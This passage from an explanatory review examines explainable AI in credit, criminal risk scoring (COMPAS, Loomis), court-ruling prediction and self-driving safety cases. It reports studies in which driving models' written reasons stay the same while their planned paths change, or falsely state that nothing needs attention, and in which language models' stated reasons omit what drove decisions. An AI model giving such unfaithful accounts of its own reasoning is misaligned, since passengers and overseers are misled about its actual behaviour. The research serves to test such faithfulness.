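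The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' opinions on compliance were closely tied to whether an explanation enabled people to exercise their rights, which is different from the faithfulness on which SHAP scored well in Sovrano and colleagues' comparison. With so few participants and an invented case, the study can't establish what lawyers in general think or what a court would decide. It is still a useful warning, because the experts were dissatisfied even though the imaginary bank wasn't trying to manipulate its explanations.

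Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that consumers need a justification as well as a technical explanation. In his view, even the source code and all the model's weights wouldn't tell refused applicants what they could do. He compares the lender with a judge, whom people expect to set out the facts, the relevant law and the argument connecting them, not which neurons fired during the decision. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside credit score shouldn't be able to simply say that the score decided.

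A justification in this sense would give the applicant more to dispute than a list of factors would. "We refuse applicants whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of their income, and yours would come to 46 per cent" contains a rule and a fact, and the applicant can challenge either one. But a bank could write an equally persuasive justification that had nothing to do with the score. US law guards against this by limiting reasons to factors actually scored. Górski wants the justification in addition to the technical explanation.

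The comparison with a judge also depends on whether a successful challenge can change the decision. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if it finds that the judge's reasons don't support it, whatever the judge actually thought. A refused applicant who refutes the bank's stated reason still has the same score, so the argument makes a difference only if someone at the bank can set the score aside.

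## What do explanations establish about predictions used in courts?

Software can offer judges two kinds of prediction. A risk score estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, which researchers usually measure by new arrests or charges. A judgment prediction model uses the text of a case to predict how the court will rule. Researchers can compare both kinds of prediction with what happened. Judges can set a score aside, however, and they must give their own reasons for a decision. A ruling also needs legal grounds, and a true explanation of a prediction may not contain any.

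### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk on a scale from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with public records of new offences over two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for 6,150 black and white defendants give these rates:

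| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's main complaint was that black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who didn't reoffend to have a medium or high rating. Northpointe rejected this using a different definition of fairness. In the title of its reply, cited by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, it claimed "predictive parity", meaning that the ratings were equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures of 63 and 59 per cent are fairly close to parity. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since an imperfect score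 can't equalise all of these error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

The exact percentages need some caution, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's data on reoffending within two years. But the method was sound in principle, and it required only scores, criminal records and race, without access to the formula or explanations of individual scores.

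### A sentence and a secret formula

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on whether a defendant needs to see the formula behind a risk score used at sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups instead of him and took his sex into account.

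The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his number of arrests, and argue that the resulting score was wrong. But it restricted how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must give other, independent reasons for the sentence. Sentencing reports must warn them that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

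The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said the tool treated sex as a risk factor, while the state said it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex as a way to improve accuracy, without determining which account was true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "was a significant problem". The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the tool.

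ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A high rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, however the software used sex to produce it.

### Rebuilding the score from outside

Rudin and her co-authors tried to work out part of the formula from public data. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of several subscales and two ages, current age and age at first arrest. The researchers looked at people with no known record before their current arrest. Everything except age should add as little as possible to these people's scores, so the lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age alone. According to the documentation, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. Each extra year lowers the general score by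 about 0.056 points up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. The official description therefore seems to be wrong, or at least misleading.

They then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what remained, once with race as an input and once without. Accuracy was almost the same, so Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Based on their figures, the effect could be larger. Adding race lowered the typical error of their linear model only from 0.572 to 0.562, but a rough calculation shows that an average gap of about 0.2 points between black and white defendants with the same recorded history would be enough to produce that change. That gap is about the same size as the effect they estimate for being four years younger.

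They also dispute ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for prior crimes, age, sex and later offending. They object that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but its published model sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white ones, so black defendants may also be younger within a band, and some of the apparent effect of race could still be an effect of age. Outsiders can't resolve this, partly because the public data lack the answers to 22 questions on work, education and drug use.

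### A rule that anyone can read

The simplest alternative that Rudin and colleagues consider predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. This rule doesn't use race, but its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants because they were younger on average. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points, and a slightly longer rule that also used the number of prior offences had disparities as large as COMPAS's.

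A judge could memorise such rules. Research that Rudin and colleagues cite found that short models based on age and criminal history predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones, including on the Broward data. This makes the usual case for interpretable models especially strong here. With the age rule, people could discuss whether being young is an acceptable reason to keep someone in jail, instead of arguing about what the formula contains.

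Readable rules also make clerical errors easier to challenge, because people can check whether an error changed their score. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. The decision stood because he could show the error but not that it had changed his score. His case seriously weakens the Wisconsin court's reasoning that checking the inputs is enough for a defendant to challenge a score. COMPAS uses 137 questions, so if one entry in a hundred is wrong, about three in four forms will contain at least one mistake.

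Access to the formula would have settled some of these disputes and left others open:

| Question | Would the formula answer it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score use race or sex directly? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did a wrong entry change someone's score? | Yes | That person's answers, before and after correction |
| Do other inputs act as proxies for race? | Partly | Defendants' answers and their race |
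| Does the score predict well in Wisconsin? | No | Later offences of people scored there |
| Are errors more common in one group? | No | Scores, later offences and group membership |
| Which kind of error is worse? | No | A moral or political decision |

### What judges do with a score

The formula also wouldn't show how a score affected a sentence. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The sentencing report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor had urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. After Loomis challenged the use of the score, the judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

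The judge's own account is weak evidence of the score's influence, because the judge couldn't repeat the hearing without having seen the score, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. A comparison with unaided decisions, as in the experiments with hospital clinicians, would be better evidence.

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that judges' responses to scores may affect groups unequally, citing Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky. If judges follow a high score more readily for one group than for another, even a perfectly calibrated score could lead to unequal detention. A court system could look for this without an explanation of the scores, by comparing decisions about people from different groups with the same score, or decisions made before and after it introduced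 the tool.

### Marking the passages behind a predicted ruling

Much of the research on predicting rulings uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A model usually takes the facts section of a judgment as input and predicts whether the Court found a violation. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 68.83 per cent on a test set designed to be realistic. The paper also points out that judges couldn't rely on a prediction alone, because they have to justify their rulings.

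Many researchers therefore use software to extract a rationale, meaning the passages that led to the prediction. Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients to score each word, combined the scores by paragraph and ranked the paragraphs. Separately, a legal expert marked the paragraphs that mattered. If the expert marked eight, the researchers took the top eight from the ranking and calculated what share the expert had also marked.

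When the model predicted which articles of the Convention the Court found violated, the average overlap was 40 per cent. Choosing paragraphs at random gave 37 per cent, so the model's focus was barely distinguishable from chance. It still predicted rulings much better than chance, so it was getting useful information from somewhere else.

### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

Some of that information had no legal relevance. An older dataset treated inadmissible complaints as cases with no violation, although the Court had rejected them on formal or procedural grounds without deciding whether a violation had occurred. In these cases the facts section usually opened with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. In admissible cases these details came in an earlier section, which the dataset left out, so the facts began at a higher paragraph number. A model could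 use the paragraph numbers to tell the two kinds of case apart without understanding the complaint.

Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases and confirmed that their model relied on them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, fell from 81 to 51 out of 100. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could reverse a model's prediction. The models also used the length of the text and the country accused, although neither makes a complaint more or less justified.

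The researchers retrained the model without paragraph numbers. To remove other cues, they used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court picked out the legally irrelevant ones. They then trained the model so that a second network could not easily recover the country, the length or these words from its internal state. Overlap with the expert's paragraphs rose from 40 to 46 per cent on the article task. On the older dataset, predictions stayed about as accurate as before, so the model could do well there without the false cues.

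A more basic problem is that the models' input is written partly with hindsight. Court staff draft the facts during the proceedings but finish them only after the judges have reached a decision, so their choice of facts may hint at the outcome. Research that Santosh and colleagues cite found that rulings are harder to predict from documents written before the decision.

### Faithful passages that lawyers reject

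Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) make the most direct comparison between faithfulness and legal relevance, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They first checked the labels in the older dataset and found that only 1,143 of its 5,263 "non-violation" cases were decisions that no violation had occurred. They then built a new dataset and trained a classifier with an F1 score of 77.

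They then tested two ways of extracting passages, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns which words it can hide without changing the prediction and keeps the rest. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most. On scales where higher is better, MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. ISR did well only on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.62.

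A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged that the passages neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one in nine of the ten cases with ISR and seven with MaRC. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. Another expert, who knew the outcome, had marked whole paragraphs or long connected extracts, and these did far better on sufficiency.

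Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's "reasons" differ substantially from those of lawyers. This is probably right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model or from the extraction methods. MaRC favours short extracts and ISR limits their length, so either may leave out part of a relevant sentence. MaRC also selects passages by the same two properties that the faithfulness scores measure, so its high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. It did only moderately well in a remove-and-retrain test.

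Experts are expensive, so the researchers also used three language models to judge the extracted passages. The highest agreement with the expert was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. These models are more than two years old. Newer ones may do better, but only comparing their judgments with lawyers' can establish that.

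### Explaining Indian judgments in words

Language models can also write a legal explanation instead of marking passages. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tests this with PredEx, a new collection of 15,222 cases from India's Supreme Court and High Courts. Ten annotators, mostly law students, copied out the parts of each judgment that were central to the judge's reasoning. They were told not to add their own legal analysis, so testing a model on PredEx compares its explanation with the judge's published reasons.

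Half of the 3,044 test appeals succeeded, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other cases, reached 78 per cent. The language models were much worse:

| Language model, asked to predict and explain | Correct predictions | Word overlap with the judge's reasons (0 to 1) | Expert rating of explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 51% | 0.31 | 2.24 |
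| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0.32 | 3.06 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on PredEx | 52% | 0.50 | 2.84 |

These models are old, so their accuracy doesn't show what current ones can do. The more important finding here is that predictive accuracy, similarity to the judges' reasons and expert ratings were only loosely related. Experts rated Llama 2's explanations highest on a sample of 50 cases, at a level meaning "partially accurate", although its predictions were no better than a coin toss. Training on PredEx made its explanations more similar to the judges' reasons, but the experts rated them slightly lower. The trained model received a 5, the only rating that allows for an explanation better than the expert's, in just one of the 50 cases, yet Nigam and colleagues write that it even surpassed legal professionals.

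*Vichara* (2026), a framework for predicting and explaining appeal judgments, still uses the PredEx test cases and adds another 56 Supreme Court cases with expert explanations. A system that does well in a comparison with expert explanations has produced text that resembles an accepted explanation. To find out whether its prediction depended on the reasons in that text, someone would have to change the relevant facts and run the system again.

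### A cause of the prediction and a reason for the ruling

The experiments on rulings confuse what caused the model's output with what would justify the ruling. Researchers can investigate the cause by changing the input, but the justification depends on the law and the facts of the case. Suppose a model predicts a violation mainly because the complaint is against a particular country. An explanation that highlights the country's name is faithful and gives the developer good reason to repair the model, but no judge could cite it to justify a ruling. An explanation that instead highlights a paragraph about a prisoner who waited three years for a hearing may convince a lawyer, even though the model ignored that paragraph.

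Comparing the passages an explanation highlights with those chosen by lawyers is a poor test of whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses. It is a better test of whether the model has learned something legally relevant, but only once other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the predicted ruling is correct, because two courts can weigh the same facts differently.

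Being 22 may cause a defendant's high risk score and may also predict another arrest, but that doesn't mean youth justifies a longer sentence. The Wisconsin court made a similar point when it observed that punishment also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence, which a prediction of reoffending wasn't designed to address.

### Explanations in the form of arguments

One response is to build systems that explain their conclusions as lawyers do, through claims, objections and replies. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that this suits courts better than explanations based on examples or rules, because each side can challenge a step and add new arguments. In the simplest version, the system records the arguments and which ones attack which others. A set of arguments is defensible if none of its members attack each other and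 together they answer every attack from outside the set.

In one example, a driver hits a child who crossed on a red light. The child's side claims the driver is at fault. The driver replies that the child ran out unpredictably, and the child's side answers that the driver had time to stop. The driver says he reacted as well as he could. The child's side says he was distracted, which he disputes. The child's side also says he was speeding, and he has no reply to that.

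The standard rule accepts any defensible set of arguments that can't be enlarged and remain defensible, and this example has two. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, he reacted as well as he could, and neither side succeeds in blaming the other. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the child's side wins because its set is larger, but the rule doesn't count arguments, so the graph doesn't determine a winner. It does show the judge that the case depends on whether the driver was distracted, which is arguably more useful.

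This kind of explanation takes a lot of work, because someone has to turn the law and the facts into arguments and decide which ones conflict. Lawyers may disagree about both. More elaborate versions also need a ranking of values. In a dispute between a bank and a customer over an unauthorised payment, Prajescu and Confalonieri rank customer protection first, and the customer wins largely for that reason. It helps that the ranking is visible, but the system can't justify it. Large cases can also require a lot of computation and produce graphs that are hard to follow. Prajescu and Confalonieri use invented cases and leave testing with real courts to future work.

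If the software calculates its conclusion from the recorded arguments, those arguments explain the result, and changing one shows how it affects the conclusion. But a developer could instead have a language model predict the ruling and then write an argument for it. That argument might be legally sound even if the prediction was based on the length of the text or the country accused. In the résumé experiments, the stated reasons similarly differed from what changed the decision.

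Software that drafts arguments for a court could bias its rulings even if a judge checks each argument before adopting it. A ruling's validity depends on the reasons the court gives, and a good argument is good regardless of its source. In a hard case, though, there may be respectable arguments for both outcomes. If an irrelevant cue determines which one the software writes, every argument that reaches the judge could be sound while the selection as a whole favours one kind of party. Reading the arguments one at a time wouldn't reveal this. A court could reduce the risk by asking for the best argument on each side, and it could test for the bias by changing only the country or the applicant's name and checking whether the predicted ruling changes.

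## What safety evidence can explanations supply for self-driving vehicles?

The manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle is expected to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe, not to justify each turn it makes. Manufacturers increasingly do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An explanation of the driving software may help with some parts of that argument but not others.

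### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safety case as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a shuttle bus is very unlikely to hit a pedestrian at the crossings on its route. The argument gives the reasons for accepting the claim, often by dividing it into smaller ones. For the shuttle bus, these might be that the camera software detects pedestrians, a second sensor helps in poor light, and the brakes stop the bus in time. Evidence such as test results supports each smaller claim.

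Suppose the bus passes 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians in tests and detects every one. If it missed one pedestrian in 1,000, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result, so the test is good evidence that the miss rate is lower than that. Heat maps of the same 3,000 detections wouldn't justify a lower estimate. But if some of the maps highlighted the painted stripes of the crossing instead of the person, engineers would have a reason to test the bus where the stripes have worn away.

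In aviation or nuclear power, engineers can often trace a safety claim to components with written specifications, but nobody writes a specification for how a neural network recognises a pedestrian. Lee and colleagues list this among the reasons why traditional safety cases don't suit AI. Their own scheme accepts explanations as "mechanistic" evidence, alongside tests, field data, expert judgement and formal proofs. However, they say that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so developers may have little mechanistic evidence to offer.

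### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Four publications set out what such a safety case should contain for a car that uses machine learning. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but can't handle the situation, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. AMLAS, a guide from the University of York, divides the safety work on a machine-learning component into six stages, from defining its role to monitoring it in use.

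ISO/PAS 8800 describes how an AI failure develops. A triggering condition exposes a fault or weakness, causing an error that can spread through the system. For example, fog might hide the car ahead, so the software fails to detect it and doesn't brake. The standard requires manufacturers to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains. It also treats explainability as a safety-related property but, like the other three publications, specifies the results engineers should achieve without prescribing an explanation method.

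Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, translated the four publications into 19 criteria for explanations. They work for NVIDIA, which makes chips and driving software. The criteria cover seven stages of a vehicle's life, four of which show the range:

| Stage | What an explanation should help establish |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | The chain from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour, the size of the effect, the influence of other causes, and a list of triggering conditions |
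| Data management | Which conditions the training data cover too thinly, and which data requirements follow from known weaknesses |
| Monitoring on the road | Whether something unusual is happening, quickly enough to act on it |
| Incident investigation | Where the fault was, what was a cause and what was a symptom, whether the trigger was already known, and what to change in the safety case |

The other stages are defining safety requirements, developing the model and verifying it. Some of the criteria follow the wording of the standards closely. Others, including the size of the effect and the distinction between cause and symptom, are the researchers' interpretation of what the standards imply.

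### What the UN rules require

International rules on driverless vehicles also give the safety case a central role. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved common rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarises. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance after release, and equip it to record safety-relevant data. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The summary mentions no duty to explain the software's outputs.

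The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July with a six-month period for objections, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States. Each of them is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of it into national law, and a country that can't do so gives the UN forum its reason in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

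Neither version relies mainly on a fixed driving test. The Japanese co-chair said the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The quality of the safety argument is therefore very important, and someone independent has to check it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants manufacturers to report how far their vehicles have driven, because crash counts mean little without the distance.

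Under proposed guidance on the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". They would be explaining their safety argument to an authority, and could do so without explaining any of the vehicle's individual decisions.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to require recorded camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the images would cover roughly the last 97 metres before the event. Under the proposed guidance, people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard.

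Regulators may later add requirements for vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the path. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises an October 2026 paper in which Japan says that the decisions of such "end-to-end" systems are hard to see into, reproduce or trace to a root cause after an accident. Japan proposes identifying the problems before deciding on any special rules. The working group that will consider this holds its first meeting in December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so a requirement to explain these models' behaviour is probably some years away, if it comes at all.

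Monitoring doesn't necessarily need explanations either. The European Commission tested simple warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An authority could calculate this distance from a vehicle's recordings without understanding its software.

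### Scoring the methods

Priyadershi and colleagues asked which explanation methods could, in principle, supply what the standards require. They compared two causal methods with SHAP, Grad-CAM heat maps, counterfactual explanations and the written reasons that some driving models produce. One causal method is the structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and equations for how each effect responds. The other is causal tracing, which works back from an outcome to its causes.

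For each criterion, a method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it can't. The researchers ignore how well anyone has applied the method. On the criterion that asks for a chain of causes, a structural causal model gets 2 because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation gets 1 because it describes only one path at a time, and SHAP gets 0 because it produces a list. At each stage, they then calculate

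$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best score of any other method}}{2 \times \text{number of criteria}}$$

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8, and the next best method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5 per cent. Wherever the gap is at least 30 per cent, Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that meeting their criteria requires a causal method.

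| Stage | Best causal score | Best other score | Maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 | 3 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Incident investigation | 8 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Data management | 6 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Monitoring on the road | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0% |

No other stage has a positive gap. The researchers found that engineers were using the wrong tools or none at the top three stages in the table. SHAP was the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explainable automated driving, and causal models didn't appear in either of the two surveys the researchers consulted.

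The conclusion for each stage stays the same if any one score moves by one step. But giving the best non-causal method two more points would reduce the gap to 25 per cent for incident investigation and 17 per cent for data management, both below the threshold. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, so disagreements of that size seem quite possible. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring and have committed to downgrading any conclusion the experts dispute.

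### A test on driving clips

The researchers then tried three of the methods on one of NVIDIA's driving models, using 1,996 clips of real driving. They made 40 versions of each clip, one clean and 39 with a disturbance such as rain, fog, motion blur or a blocked sensor. The disturbances were of seven types, most at several strengths. For each version, they recorded how far the model's planned path was from the path it planned for the clean clip.

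SHAP often ranked the actual disturbance highly but was far from reliable. The study examined "silent failures", in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the model's written reasons stayed the same. SHAP ranked the disturbance among the top five features in 52.9 per cent of the matched cases. In one failure, extra brightness moved the path a long way as the vehicle approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind features such as the shape of the path.

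The structural causal model had a different weakness in that it missed some hazards. The researchers fitted its arrows to the data ten times, using different subsets of the clips. In every fit, paths of arrows led from brightness, darkness and random noise to the deviation. No fit had a path from fog, rain, motion blur or blocked sensors, although all four had measurable effects. Loosening the statistical threshold added a path from fog but not from the other three. An engineer who took the diagram as a complete list of hazards would have wrongly concluded that rain did not affect this model.

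Finally, the researchers trained a program to work out the root cause of a failure from its later effects. It was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 30.8 per cent it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. This is the most important result for accident investigation, because investigators also have to work back from the effects to the cause. SHAP had an easier task because its list of features included the strength of each disturbance, which investigators aren't given after a crash.

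### Does causal evidence need a causal method?

The scores measure the form of an explanation, so a diagram that shows a chain can get a full score even if every arrow is in the wrong place. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the right form as necessary but not sufficient. A safety engineer would surely prefer a correct list to an incorrect diagram, yet the highest-scoring method in the clip test missed four of the seven disturbances.

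The result also depends on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's technical sense, in which a causal claim describes what would happen if someone intervened. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for a well-reasoned account of how one thing led to another. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the technical reading some support because it lists causal Bayesian networks, a related kind of diagram, among its analysis techniques, though listing them doesn't make them mandatory. An engineer could also write out the chain from fog to missed car to late braking and test each step without explanation software. The researchers accept that other readings would favour causal methods less.

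They also argue that SHAP can only describe associations and can't answer questions about interventions, however well someone applies it. This goes too far. In the two-feature credit model, fixing a short history for everyone raised the average score from 0.325 to 0.5. That is an intervention on the model: someone sets an input and records how the output changes. SHAP averages many such changes. (Versions of SHAP that account for dependence between features differ, because fixing one feature also changes the likely values of the others.)

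However, changing a model's inputs is different from changing the world. Setting only a "fog" input to its highest value shows how the model responds to that input, but real fog also makes other drivers slow down and switch on their lights. SHAP would also still produce only a list, which wouldn't show that the fog mattered because it hid the car ahead. The criticism that SHAP doesn't supply a causal chain is therefore correct, even if the more general argument is too strong.

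In the clip test, SHAP was applied to a separate model, built from decision trees, that used a table of features to predict the deviation. That model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in clips it hadn't seen. Its SHAP values could therefore be correct and still reveal little about why the driving model changed its path.

The study's best causal evidence came from comparing clean and disturbed versions of the same clips. Because the researchers added the disturbances themselves, the average difference between the versions measures each disturbance's effect on the driving model. This comparison detected all seven types of disturbance. It is an experiment, much like a matched-pair test, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational. A manufacturer that wants to know whether fog confuses its model can add fog to recordings and measure the effect. A structural causal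 model is more useful where nobody can run the experiment, for example in road data where fog, darkness and light traffic tend to occur together.

### Cars that state their reasons

Some driving models write down their reasons as they plan. These are called vision-language-action models because they take in images and text and produce actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, for example, plans the next 6.4 seconds as a path of 64 points and adds a sentence such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead". Language models' written reasoning about loans and job applicants often left out what had changed the decision, so driving explanations need testing too.

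Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo R1 on the same number of driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of disturbance. They counted the text as changed if even one word was different. They counted a path as having moved if it passed a threshold of 5 metres, on a measure that needs some explanation below. Here are the results for six of the disturbances:

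| Disturbance | Text changed | Path moved | Text changed, when the path moved | Text changed, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Glare | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

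The text and the path clearly tend to change together, but an alarm based on changes in the text would miss many changes in the path. In heavy fog, the path moved in about 944 of the 1,996 scenes, and in about 378 of those the text stayed exactly the same. Similarly, in a larger test by Priyadershi and colleagues, the stated reasons changed in only 48.4 per cent of the quarter of disturbed clips with the largest deviations.

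The deviations are smaller than they first appear. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report an average deviation of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't, but they calculate these figures by squaring the deviations at all 64 points, adding them up and taking the square root. The typical deviation at a single point is an eighth as large, about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Likewise, their 5-metre threshold corresponds to about 0.6 metres at a typical point. They describe a deviation above the threshold as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but they seem to have misread their own measure.

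A different path isn't always worse. Severe noise changed most paths, but the average error, measured against what the human driver in the recording did, rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. In darkness, the error hardly changed. An alarm based on the text would therefore show that the model had changed its plan, which is worth knowing, but not whether the new plan was dangerous.

Chance may also explain part of the link. The model picks its words partly at random. The researchers used the same random seed for every run to make the runs comparable, but a tiny change in the image can still change which word the model picks. If the model also uses random numbers to plan the path, a longer or shorter sentence could change which numbers it draws, and so change the path for a reason unrelated to the sentence's meaning. Running the clean clips with several seeds would show how often the text and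 path change when nothing is wrong with the images.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared texts only with other texts and paths only with other paths, so their results don't measure how often the text describes the manoeuvre correctly. In one worrying example, under severe noise, the sentence about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The new sentence may describe the new plan faithfully, since the model had lost track of the other vehicle. But it is false about the road and would have wrongly reassured a passenger who read it. The text was worded just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones.

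In another experiment, the researchers limited the model's written reasons to a single word or part of a word. On average, its error was 11.8 per cent lower when it could write the reasons in full, and lane changes improved the most. Writing the reasons therefore seems to help the model plan, but this doesn't establish that the model follows them. Cutting the text off also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and the extra computation involved in writing more may help whatever the words are. A better test would replace one stated reason, such as a braking car, with another and check whether the path changed accordingly.

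The text alarm can't yet work in a real car. It compares the model's text with what the model would have written for clean images, which aren't available on a foggy road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest checking instead for sudden changes from one moment to the next. Speed is also a problem. On the processor they used, the model took 8 to 15 seconds to plan the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

### Stated reasons inside a safety case

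Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, show where a model's stated reasons might fit into a safety case. Their example is SimLingo, a driving model that follows instructions in everyday language and comments on its driving. They began with a hazard analysis that lists what the system has to do, how each function could fail, and what those failures would lead to in nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing. They then rated each dangerous event by severity, likelihood and controllability, and set safety goals for the most serious ones.

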